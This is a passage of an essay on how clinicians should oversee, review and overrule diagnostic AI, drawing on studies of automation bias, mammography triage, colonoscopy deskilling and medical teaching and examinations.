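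That fall may mean that the radiologists had learned how good the software was, or that they had stopped checking it properly. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, because they don't know how many of the rejected flags were real clots. The share of scans on which radiologists diagnosed a clot hardly changed, from 10.1% before the software arrived to 10.3% afterwards.

### Who should have the last word

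Many people who write about medical AI think a clinician should always make the final decision. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 13 of which said the clinician remains responsible. One reason for giving clinicians the final decision is that they may have information the machine lacks, as Adam Hart did when he saw his patient's dialysis catheter. Another is that the right treatment depends partly on what the patient wants.

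A third reason is that machines can go wrong when conditions change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's software for reading mammograms ran at 12 British screening sites, the data differed from the earlier data and the researchers had to reset the threshold. This is a good argument for having people monitor the software, but a weaker one for having a doctor approve every result, since such a shift is easier to see in the statistics than in any one scan.

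The first argument for letting the machine decide some cases rests on the finding from Vaccaro and colleagues. If the machine is better than the doctor and her vetoes make the result worse, some patients miss a correct diagnosis because she has the final say. Wu and colleagues add that AI systems will produce too many recommendations for anyone to keep reviewing each one carefully. Where specialists are scarce, the alternative to a machine's decision may be a long wait or no decision.

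Researchers have already tested AI without a clinician checking its results in some narrow tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for eye damage, and no specialist checked its results at the point of care. It detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD study, AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists did. The ratio of AI detections to theirs was 0.98, with a range of uncertainty from 0.93 to 1.04.

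Screening of this kind asks one question about many similar people, and a positive result normally leads to an examination by a person. The danger is in the negatives. About one in eight people with diabetic eye disease would get a false all-clear, and no doctor would be looking at that result. (Doctors who screen also miss disease, so this is a reason to compare the two and not a reason to refuse.)

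A hospital can accept much of both arguments, because doctors can keep the power to overrule any result without reviewing every one. The hospital then has to judge how much a doctor's review adds for each kind of case. Review probably adds a great deal when someone has to choose a treatment for an elderly woman with two possible illnesses, but it may add nothing to a clear eye scan, provided that somebody regularly tests the software's all-clears and the patient can ask for a doctor.

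### When the machine is wrong

A doctor's authority to overrule an AI protects patients only if she notices when the AI is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether people learn to notice such errors by seeing how patients do, in two experiments with an invented disease and an invented drug.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as only slightly sensitive. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were false, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it.

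| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled slightly sensitive | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: drug's effectiveness as judged by physicians (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: drug's effectiveness as judged by physicians (0 to 100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

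The physicians' decisions help explain the first result. Because they treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, about 19 of those 30 would have recovered on average, compared with 14 of the other 30. Anyone who only remembered which group had done better would have thought the AI was right. Finding the mistake required comparing treated with untreated patients within each group, and each physician had left only about three of the highly sensitive patients untreated.

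This can't explain the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often whatever the physicians did. The physicians believed in a useless drug, and believed in it more for the patients the AI had recommended.

The physicians knew nothing about the patients except the label, and nobody had told them that the AI might be unreliable. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI could have been reasonable at first. In practice, doctors have examinations, test results and medical knowledge to check a label against. But they rarely see 60 similar patients in a row and learn each result immediately, so in this respect the task was easier than clinical work. A hospital shouldn't count on its doctors to discover a machine's errors just by working with it.

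Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an AI assistant in a setting closer to an ordinary appointment. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 deliberately difficult spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant listened and suggested diagnoses during each conversation, but the doctor could see the suggestions only in a random selection of consultations.

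Doctors could name up to three diagnoses. The right one was among them 62.3% of the time when they couldn't see the assistant's suggestions and 74.6% when they could. This comparison somewhat overstates the assistant's benefit, because the doctors without it weren't allowed to look anything up. Someone from the company that makes the assistant also co-wrote the study.

When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. The difference could be due to chance. Doctors often made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion, so a doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion hasn't necessarily been misled by it.

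The study's counts also allow a rough estimate of how many of the assistant's mistakes the doctors corrected. Assuming that a correct first diagnosis always counted as agreeing with a correct suggestion, doctors who saw a wrong suggestion still put the right diagnosis first in 6 of 51 consultations, compared with 14 of 47 for doctors who didn't see it. Seeing the suggestion seems to have lowered the formula's $Rc$ from about 30% to 12%. The numbers are small, and Cusacovich and colleagues didn't set out to test this.

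The assistant helped most with the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 44 percentage points. In the easiest quarter, accuracy fell by about 8 points. Part of this pattern is an artefact, because the researchers measured difficulty by how well unassisted doctors had done, and a case they happened to get right every time could hardly show an improvement. Still, a doctor who already knows the answer probably has more to lose than to gain from a suggestion.

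### Dividing the work

Hospitals have several ways to reduce these problems, and each works by a different mechanism.

The simplest arrangement is to have the doctor record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. She can then compare the two, and the AI's advice can't shape her first impression. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), for instance, one group of radiologists had to enter a provisional diagnosis and click a button before the AI's result appeared, while the other group saw the X-ray and the result together.

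There is little evidence so far that recording a judgement before consulting the AI produces better diagnoses. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who used an AI throughout their reasoning did as well as those who consulted it afterwards, and sometimes better. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it came first or second. Committing to an answer may also make a doctor more inclined to defend it. The best reason for recording a first judgement is that it shows afterwards whether the AI changed the doctor's mind. A hospital without time to do this for every patient could do it for a random sample.

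With AI as a second reader, the doctor works normally and the software looks for what she has missed. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed 231 Turkish emergency physicians 20 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with a collapsed lung. After giving a first answer, the physicians saw the same X-ray marked by AI and said whether they would order a CT scan. In the subtle cases, they had missed the collapse 339 times at first, and after the AI's alert they said they would order a scan in 211 of these. The share of patients without a collapsed lung for whom they would order a scan rose by about 6 percentage points.

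This is how a second reader ought to work. But because the AI was right about all 20 X-rays, the study can't show how many needless scans a false alarm would cause, or how often a blank result would reassure a doctor who was right to be worried.

Sorting cases by risk has by far the best evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish mammography trial, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious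 areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of mammograms needed only one reader.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that came to light between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
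| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. Chance could explain the difference in cancers found between screenings, but the trial was designed to show only that the AI group was no more than 20% worse. It succeeded fairly narrowly, since the margin of error runs from 35% better to 18% worse. As Sánchez points out, the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

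A radiologist still judged every mammogram, but the machine determined how much human attention each woman received, so the trial falls somewhere between the two views about who should make the final decision. The results support the arrangement as a whole, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from the sorting and how much from the marks, or whether radiologists were right when they dismissed a mark. The results do show that hospitals can reduce human checks on low-risk cases without an evident loss, if they keep those checks where they are most useful.

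Some systems go further and decide the clear cases themselves, referring only uncertain ones to a clinician. For example, a system might class 80% of patients as clear and be right about 98% of them, but be right about only 58% of the rest, giving an overall accuracy of 90%. If a doctor decides the uncertain cases instead and is right about 75% of them, overall accuracy rises to about 93%, and she sees only a fifth of the patients. The pneumonia software's 81% case would probably be referred to her.

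Sending clinicians only the uncertain cases depends on the machine reliably flagging them, and it may fail to do so. Wu and colleagues say that language models can't reliably signal uncertainty, and the chest X-ray networks that Chapagai and colleagues tested were only moderately good at it. No clinician would see a mistake that the machine made with high confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided tasks between people and AI in advance, and although the average result was favourable, it could have been due to chance. A hospital that tries this arrangement should still send clinicians a random sample of the confident cases.

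Finally, a hospital can ask for a third opinion when the doctor and the software disagree. In the study of lung clots, radiologists and software disagreed about 33 scans in every 1,000, and the software alone reported a clot in roughly half of those. Having another radiologist read only the disputed scans would cost a small fraction of what it would cost to have every scan read twice. That radiologist should see both answers without knowing which came from the software, because she might otherwise side with her colleague out of loyalty or with the software out of caution.

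Mammography again provides some evidence. In one part of ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a meeting of radiologists, even if neither reader had noticed anything. The meeting decided whether to recall the woman, so no single radiologist could dismiss the AI's warning and the AI couldn't recall her by itself. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading.

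A third opinion sought only when the doctor and the machine disagree can't catch a mistake they both make. It also takes time that an emergency department may not have. The doctor in the pneumonia case shouldn't leave her patient untreated while she looks for a colleague. She could examine the woman before checking the machine's output, use that output as a second reading, start the antibiotics, and ask a senior doctor about the fluid.

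### Reviewing overrules and acceptances

Whichever arrangement a hospital chooses, it needs to review its doctors' decisions to know whether they overrule AI well. Strong and colleagues found that only six of 140 studies proposed documenting when and how AI had influenced a decision, and only six proposed monitoring systems in use. There is therefore little direct evidence about how to run such a review, but studies of overruling suggest what it needs.

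The log should contain:

- the machine's output, its version and settings, and the data it received
- whether and when the clinician saw the output, and her own earlier judgement if she recorded one
- her final decision and what the patient actually received, including any part of the advice she followed
- any fact she relied on that the machine didn't have
- whether she needed somebody's permission to overrule, and whether she got it
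- which test or later event should settle who was right, and when to look for it

Software can record most of this automatically. The clinician should have to add at most one line in her own words, since menus of override reasons produce many unreliable answers. The item about permission matters because without it, the log would show a nurse who objected but gave way, like Melissa Beebe, as having agreed.

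#### Choosing which cases to check

Reviewers can't check everything, and they may be tempted to check only the overrules. Consider a hospital whose software makes 10,000 recommendations in a year. Doctors overrule 600 and accept 9,400. Reviewers pick 200 overrules and 300 acceptances at random. Among the overrules, they find that the machine was right in 120 and wrong in 80, and that the doctor's own answer was right in 60 of those 80. Among the acceptances, the machine was wrong in 12. Scaled up to the whole year, this gives:

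| | Overruled | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 360 | 9,024 |
| Machine wrong | 240 (doctor right in 180) | 376 |

When the doctors overruled the machine, they corrected 180 mistakes and introduced 360, a net loss of 180 correct decisions. They also accepted 376 of the machine's mistakes, more than they corrected. They need to overrule different cases. A manager who saw only the overrules would tell them to overrule less, but general advice to trust the machine more would probably lead them to accept even more of its mistakes.

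The estimate of 376 is rough because it comes from 12 cases. The true number could plausibly be between about 220 and 650. Reviewers can improve the estimate by checking more acceptances where mistakes are likely or dangerous, such as those where the machine was unsure or the patient belonged to a group that was rare in its tests. They must then adjust the estimate for having chosen these patients more often.

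#### Deciding who was right

It can be hard to establish whether the radiologist or the software was right. In the study of lung clots, only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, and doctors presumably ordered those scans for patients who worried them. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software did not detect, both radiologist and software found no clot on 54% of the later scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment or the body itself may have dissolved a real clot in the meantime.

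Treatment hides errors in the same way elsewhere. If the woman in the emergency department recovers after getting both antibiotics and a drug that removes fluid, her recovery doesn't show which illness she had. Reviewers need a result that the decision couldn't have changed, such as a heart scan done the same day or a careful second reading of the original X-ray.

Clinicians' agreement with an AI is not enough to show that its diagnoses are correct. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. They had already seen the list when they chose, so this figure can't show how often it was right.

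Reviewers should first see the case as it stood when the doctor made the decision, with the doctor's and the machine's answers unlabelled, and say which they would have chosen. Only then should they learn what happened to the patient. This lets them judge whether the decision was reasonable separately from whether it was correct, since a doctor can overrule the machine for good reasons and still be wrong, or be right by luck.

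If the clinician recorded her first judgement, reviewers can also say what the machine did to it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) uses categories of this kind for pathologists who diagnosed cases with and without AI. A hospital could adapt them and add one for good overrules:

| First judgement | Machine | Final decision | Category |
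|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Improvement through the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Missed opportunity |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful adoption |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Good overrule |

Unless the log includes the first judgement, cases in the last category look the same as cases in which the doctor was unsure and the machine's odd answer made her think again.

#### Keeping the log from becoming a tool of blame

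Logging every disagreement between a doctor and a machine could frighten doctors into agreeing with the machine. Burns, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *How decontextualised risk information affects clinicians’ understanding of risk and uncertainty*, interviewed nine family doctors in Cornwall about risk scores and test results they hadn't asked for. When these conflicted with their own judgement, several felt pushed into tests or referrals they thought unnecessary. One worried about how a recorded score would look to anyone who read the notes later if the patient turned out to have sepsis. The sample is small, but the law gives doctors some reason for this fear.

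The same doctors found it reassuring to discuss a decision with a colleague. That suggests running the review as a regular meeting of peers, using anonymised cases of both kinds. The review should show doctors their good overrules as well as their bad ones, and it should give harmful acceptances as much attention as harmful overrules, since otherwise the safest course for a doctor is to accept every AI decision.

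Hospitals should also avoid ranking individual clinicians by how often they overrule the software. In the study of lung clots, some radiologists rejected half of the software's flags and others almost none, but the average radiologist read only about ten of these scans a month, of which the software flagged about one. With some 13 flags a year, the difference between rejecting three and rejecting six could easily be luck. Rates of overruling are more reliable when grouped by type of case, and more useful because the hospital can change how it handles a type of case.

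Each doctor could see her own results in private. The reviewers should give managers a doctor's name only for something like falsified records or a repeated refusal to look at the patient, and the hospital should tell doctors this in advance. It shouldn't promise more secrecy than it can deliver, since a court may be able to demand the log.

Doctors are more likely to be candid if they see that the review also leads to changes in the machine. When most overrules of a particular alert prove right, the hospital should have the alert corrected or switch it off. When most are wrong, it could show doctors the figures, or ask for a second opinion before anyone overrules that alert again. It shouldn't forbid overruling, however poor the doctors' record, because a nurse in Adam Hart's position would then have to give the fluid.

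## What medical education should teach about explaining and overruling

Adam Hart could refuse to give the fluid because he knew what a dialysis catheter meant. A nurse who had only ever followed the instructions on the screen would have had no grounds to object. Clinicians need to be able to judge a patient without the machine in order to overrule it, and those who rely on it every day may lose that ability or never acquire it.

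Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. Experience seemed to matter little when the suggestions were right: inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time and very experienced ones 82.3%. When the suggestions were wrong, the figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%, so even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. Wrong suggestions were far more common than in real screening, but a hospital that looked only at everyday results might still not notice that its junior staff rarely overruled the AI when it was wrong.

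*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) distinguishes deskilling (losing an ability) from "never-skilling" (failing to develop it) and "mis-skilling" (learning the AI's mistakes). It cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers about clinical cases.

### Does working with AI erode skill?

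The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, which they used on some days and not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of the 648 after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

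Six points is a large fall, but AI may not have caused all of it. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. As a result, they did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, on somewhat different patients. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for every difference between the two groups. The two centres where the rate fell most had also started with the highest rates, which may have been partly luck, so their rates might have fallen somewhat without AI.

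On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the old rate without AI. That is odd, because across 20 trials such software raised the rate by about 8 points on average. Two explanations fit the figures. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest, the trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in their control groups had become worse at working without it.

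Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted colonoscopies that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates in their rows of the table aren't comparable with the Polish ones:

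| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors runs from roughly 23% to 31%, so the study could have missed a loss almost as large as the Polish one. For the less experienced doctors, the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, and ordinary progress could have hidden some harm. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

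Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear once AI is gone. If so, the doctors probably still knew how to search but searched less hard on days without the software. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), fits this explanation less well. It followed doctors at one hospital for three years as they worked both with and without AI, much as the Polish doctors did. Their detection rate without AI did not decline, and those who had already been good at finding adenomas got better. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this robust evidence against deskilling but notes that the team included developers of the software. The study also left out novices.

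The evidence about trainees is thin. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 colonoscopies each on their own, all without AI, those who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They also spent about a minute longer looking, perhaps because they had learned to search carefully from the software's frequent alerts. The study covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to train with or without AI. The paper cites detection rates among trainees ranging from 14% to 36%, so the gap could easily be due to the AI group having three slightly better trainees.

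This evidence concerns only finding growths on a screen, and it doesn't show that AI inevitably makes doctors worse. Doctors may forget other skills more or less easily, such as diagnosing breathlessness or noticing errors in a machine's reasoning. A teaching hospital would do better to test its own staff without AI than to assume how well they retain these skills.

Medical education also has to decide which skills are worth keeping. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who leave one task to a machine can give more attention to others. They consider this unsafe only if nobody keeps the skills needed when the machine is absent or misleading. They want hospitals to measure performance separately with and without AI, and to schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off. If the software is good, switching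 it off for real patients makes their care worse. With X-rays, this is easy to avoid by running the software in the background and showing its findings only after the trainee has read the image.

### A course is not enough

Courses on the strengths and faults of AI don't fully protect doctors from being misled by it. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM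 Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

| | Error-free suggestions | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians given flawed advice were right roughly 62% of the time on the three cases with errors. They therefore resisted the errors more often than not, but would have done much better with sound advice.

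As Sánchez points out, the trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. It does show that a doctor who knows chatbots make mistakes can still fail to recognize a particular wrong answer, since that requires knowing the disease.

Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Much of what students need is therefore the old skill of checking advice, whoever gives it, and a course devoted to the peculiarities of AI could fail to teach it.

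### Supervising a trainee who uses AI

Abdulnour and colleagues offer supervisors a scheme called DEFT-AI, short for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of slides for clinical teachers, compares it to the "one-minute preceptor", an older method for brief teaching on the ward. Suppose a student has asked a chatbot about the 76-year-old woman and reports that she has pneumonia. The supervisor would go through these steps:

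1. **Diagnosis.** She asks the student what he thought was wrong and what he typed into the chatbot. It may turn out that he never mentioned the swollen ankles.
2. **Evidence.** She asks which findings support pneumonia and which count against it, and whether he read the sources that the chatbot cited.
3. **Feedback.** He works out where his reasoning differed from the chatbot's, and which of them was right.
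4. **Teaching.** She explains how a failing heart causes fluid in the lungs, and points out that a chatbot can't allow for a finding it never received.
5. **AI recommendation.** She advises him on how to use the tool safely next time.

The scheme comes from a review article, which can't show that students taught this way catch more errors. But the first step addresses a real difficulty. Once the student has read the chatbot's answer, neither he nor his supervisor can easily tell what he would have thought without it.

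It makes sense for students, before they see the AI's output, to write down a diagnosis, how sure they are of it, and one finding that would change their minds. Even if this doesn't make their diagnoses more accurate, it shows them what they can't yet do and gives their supervisors something definite to correct.

Thinking aloud serves a similar purpose. In a handout, the American allergists' academy (AAAAI, 2026) tells supervisors to begin DEFT-AI by having the learner "think out loud". A supervisor who listens can hear that the student has forgotten to consider heart failure, but not how much weight he gives each finding.

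Students should also practise changing their minds. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, though nobody tested this. If they did, a supervisor who praises only the students who overrule the AI could make the problem worse.

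### Practice on planted errors

A student who works with a good system will see few of its mistakes and may not recognise those he does see. Teachers can plant errors in written or simulated cases, as Qazi and colleagues did, and tell the students afterwards which advice was wrong. For the woman with pneumonia, a teacher could vary the exercise like this:

- The system has processed last spring's X-ray.
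- Nobody has entered the swollen ankles.
- The diagnosis is right, but the recommended fluid would be dangerous because the patient also has a weak heart.
- The advice is entirely right, but the explanation looks strange.
- The system displays no warning although the patient is seriously ill.

Teachers could easily forget the last of these, because it involves no recommendation to reject. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British mammogram readers examined cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it. They had apparently treated the absence of a mark as a sign that the breast was healthy.

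The exercises must also include plenty of correct advice. If the machine is wrong in half of the cases, students will learn that objecting is usually worthwhile, and they would do harm on a ward where it is right 95% of the time. The teacher should tell them how often the real system is wrong, and about which patients.

### Showing doctors their own weights

Another kind of teaching deals with the doctor's own judgement. Judgement analysis uses regression to infer how much weight a doctor gives each finding. It began as a research method, but in *Clinical judgement analysis* (1983) Kirwan, Chaput De Saintonge and colleagues proposed using it to reduce disagreement between rheumatologists. *Analysis of clinical judgment helps to improve agreement* (1988) reported that it reduced disagreement when doctors assessed rheumatoid arthritis.

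In a lesson, the teacher would show a doctor the weights she stated beside the ones calculated from her ratings. The doctor in the earlier invented example would see that swollen ankles had affected her ratings far less than she thought. She may decide that the ankles deserve more attention, or that her habit is sound and only her description was wrong. The teacher would then have her rate a second set of cases to see whether her weighting had changed.

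Feedback on weights can't remove every disagreement. Kirwan and colleagues found that some rheumatologists applied their own policies inconsistently, so that they disagreed with colleagues whose policies were much like theirs. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ measure how well the equations fit two doctors' ratings, and $G$ is the correlation between the two equations' predictions, the correlation between the doctors' ratings is

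$$r = G R_1 R_2$$

provided that whatever the equations miss in one doctor is unrelated to what they miss in the other. Two doctors with identical weights have a $G$ of 1. If each equation explains 73% of the variance, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are both about 0.85, and the doctors' ratings still correlate at only 0.73. Such doctors need practice in applying their policy steadily, perhaps with a checklist, and a discussion of their weights would achieve little.

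Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since two doctors can settle on the same bad policy. Where the true diagnoses are known, the teacher should add a third set of weights, the ones that best predict the disease.

Teachers could extend the method to AI advice by treating the AI's output as one more finding. They would write cases in which otherwise identical patients come with different outputs, and calculate how much the output changes a doctor's rating. Many doctors would probably say that they use AI only as a check, but the regression might show that the output affects their ratings more than everything else on the page, or not at all. The right weight depends on how good the system is, so doctors should learn to give an excellent system more weight than a poor one.

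### Machine explanations as teaching material

Students already ask chatbots to explain diseases, and the answers are uneven. Sánchez cites a study in which experts assessed GPT-4's summaries of 184 diseases, covering who gets each disease, how it develops and its signs. They judged 56.0% of the summaries good enough for teaching, 28.3% partly deficient and 15.8% inadequate. Newer models may well do better, but a beginner would struggle to tell which summaries are good enough.

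An explanation of an AI's decision can get the medicine wrong or misdescribe how the AI reached the decision. A student learning about pneumonia mainly needs the medicine to be correct. If a chatbot correctly explains why infection often settles in one part of a lung, he has learned something true even if the chatbot based its diagnosis on an old note in the record. A student learning when to overrule the AI needs an accurate account of how it reached its decision, because otherwise he would learn to trust it for reasons it never used.

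Fluent explanations make both mistakes easy to miss. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, most radiologists followed GPT-4 even when it had reached the right diagnosis by faulty steps. This would not have harmed their patients, but a student could have learned the faulty steps and applied them to the next patient. Teachers should therefore assess the reasoning even when the answer is right.

Students can learn more by experimenting with a model than by reading its explanations. With the invented pneumonia software, they could predict how the 81% would change if the temperature were normal, then enter a normal temperature and check. They could also search the graphs of an interpretable model, such as the one from Caruana and colleagues, for the graph that makes asthma look protective. That exercise would also teach some medicine, because students would have to work out how hospital treatment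 produced the pattern.

The same scepticism should apply to the students' own explanations. Teachers can't expect them to report exactly what influenced them, but can expect a reason that a colleague could check, such as "both ankles are swollen, and she had a heart attack two years ago", rather than "clinical judgement".

### What professional bodies ask for

*Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025) is more specific than a general call for AI literacy. It sets out the position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, which a panel reached by formal consensus. Basic competence in ordinary endoscopy comes first, followed by knowledge of how AI works. Doctors should also learn to recognise the biases that affect people who work with AI and to avoid relying on it too much, and units should keep monitoring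 performance after they introduce it. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish and Norwegian studies, so the society has presumably heard the arguments on both sides about deskilling.

Elsewhere, much of the material is optional for teachers. The University of California, San Francisco offers a short lesson on *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI*. The AAAAI handout refers readers to webinars on AI from the Association of American Medical Colleges, and Ochsner's slides are meant to give supervisors something they can use "tomorrow on rounds". None of these is a licensing rule. European hospitals, however, will have to give the people who oversee high-risk AI the necessary training once the AI Act's duties apply to medical devices, and they will need some way to show that the training worked.

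### Examining the ability to overrule

An examination could begin with cases that the candidate has to diagnose without AI. In the second part, she would record a diagnosis, see a machine's advice, and then decide what to do. Suppose there are 40 such cases with two possible diagnoses each, and the advice is right in 24 and wrong in 16. Examiners would count the right advice she follows and the wrong advice she rejects. Three invented candidates show why they need both figures:

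| Candidate | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Accuracy in the exam | Accuracy on a ward where the machine is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 100% | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Distrusts the machine | 70% | 90% | 78% | 72% |
| Chooses well | 95% | 60% | 81% | 91.5% |

A simple exam mark would put the distrustful candidate far ahead of the one who follows everything, even though the distrustful candidate would make almost three times as many mistakes on the ward. If examiners adjusted the marks to match the ward, the candidate who follows everything would come within two points of the best, despite contributing nothing. The fairest solution is to set a minimum for each rate. Even then, a candidate who rejects 70% of wrong advice in the long run could easily reject between 8 and 14 of the 16 wrong answers in the exam, so it could identify serious weaknesses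 but couldn't rank candidates finely.

The candidate's first diagnosis also matters for marking. If she was already right and then agrees with the machine, she hasn't shown that she can take advice. Examiners learn more when correct advice leads her to change a wrong diagnosis, or when she keeps a correct one despite wrong advice. They should also give credit for ordering a quick test that would settle the diagnosis, or for accepting the recommended antibiotics but refusing the recommended fluid.

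To check her reasons, examiners could ask whether the finding she names is present and relevant, as a colleague would. They could also present the same patient again later in the exam, with minor details changed and that finding removed. If she said that the swollen ankles decided the matter but makes the same decision without them, her account was probably wrong. One pair of cases proves little, since she may have had several good reasons, but a pattern over several pairs would be worth discussing with her.

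Nurses should also take a version of this exam, with a scene where a senior colleague tells them to follow the alert. Melissa Beebe knew enough to doubt the alert she received but didn't feel free to refuse. A candidate in that position should be able to say what is wrong, name the finding that shows it, and reach someone with the authority to change the order.
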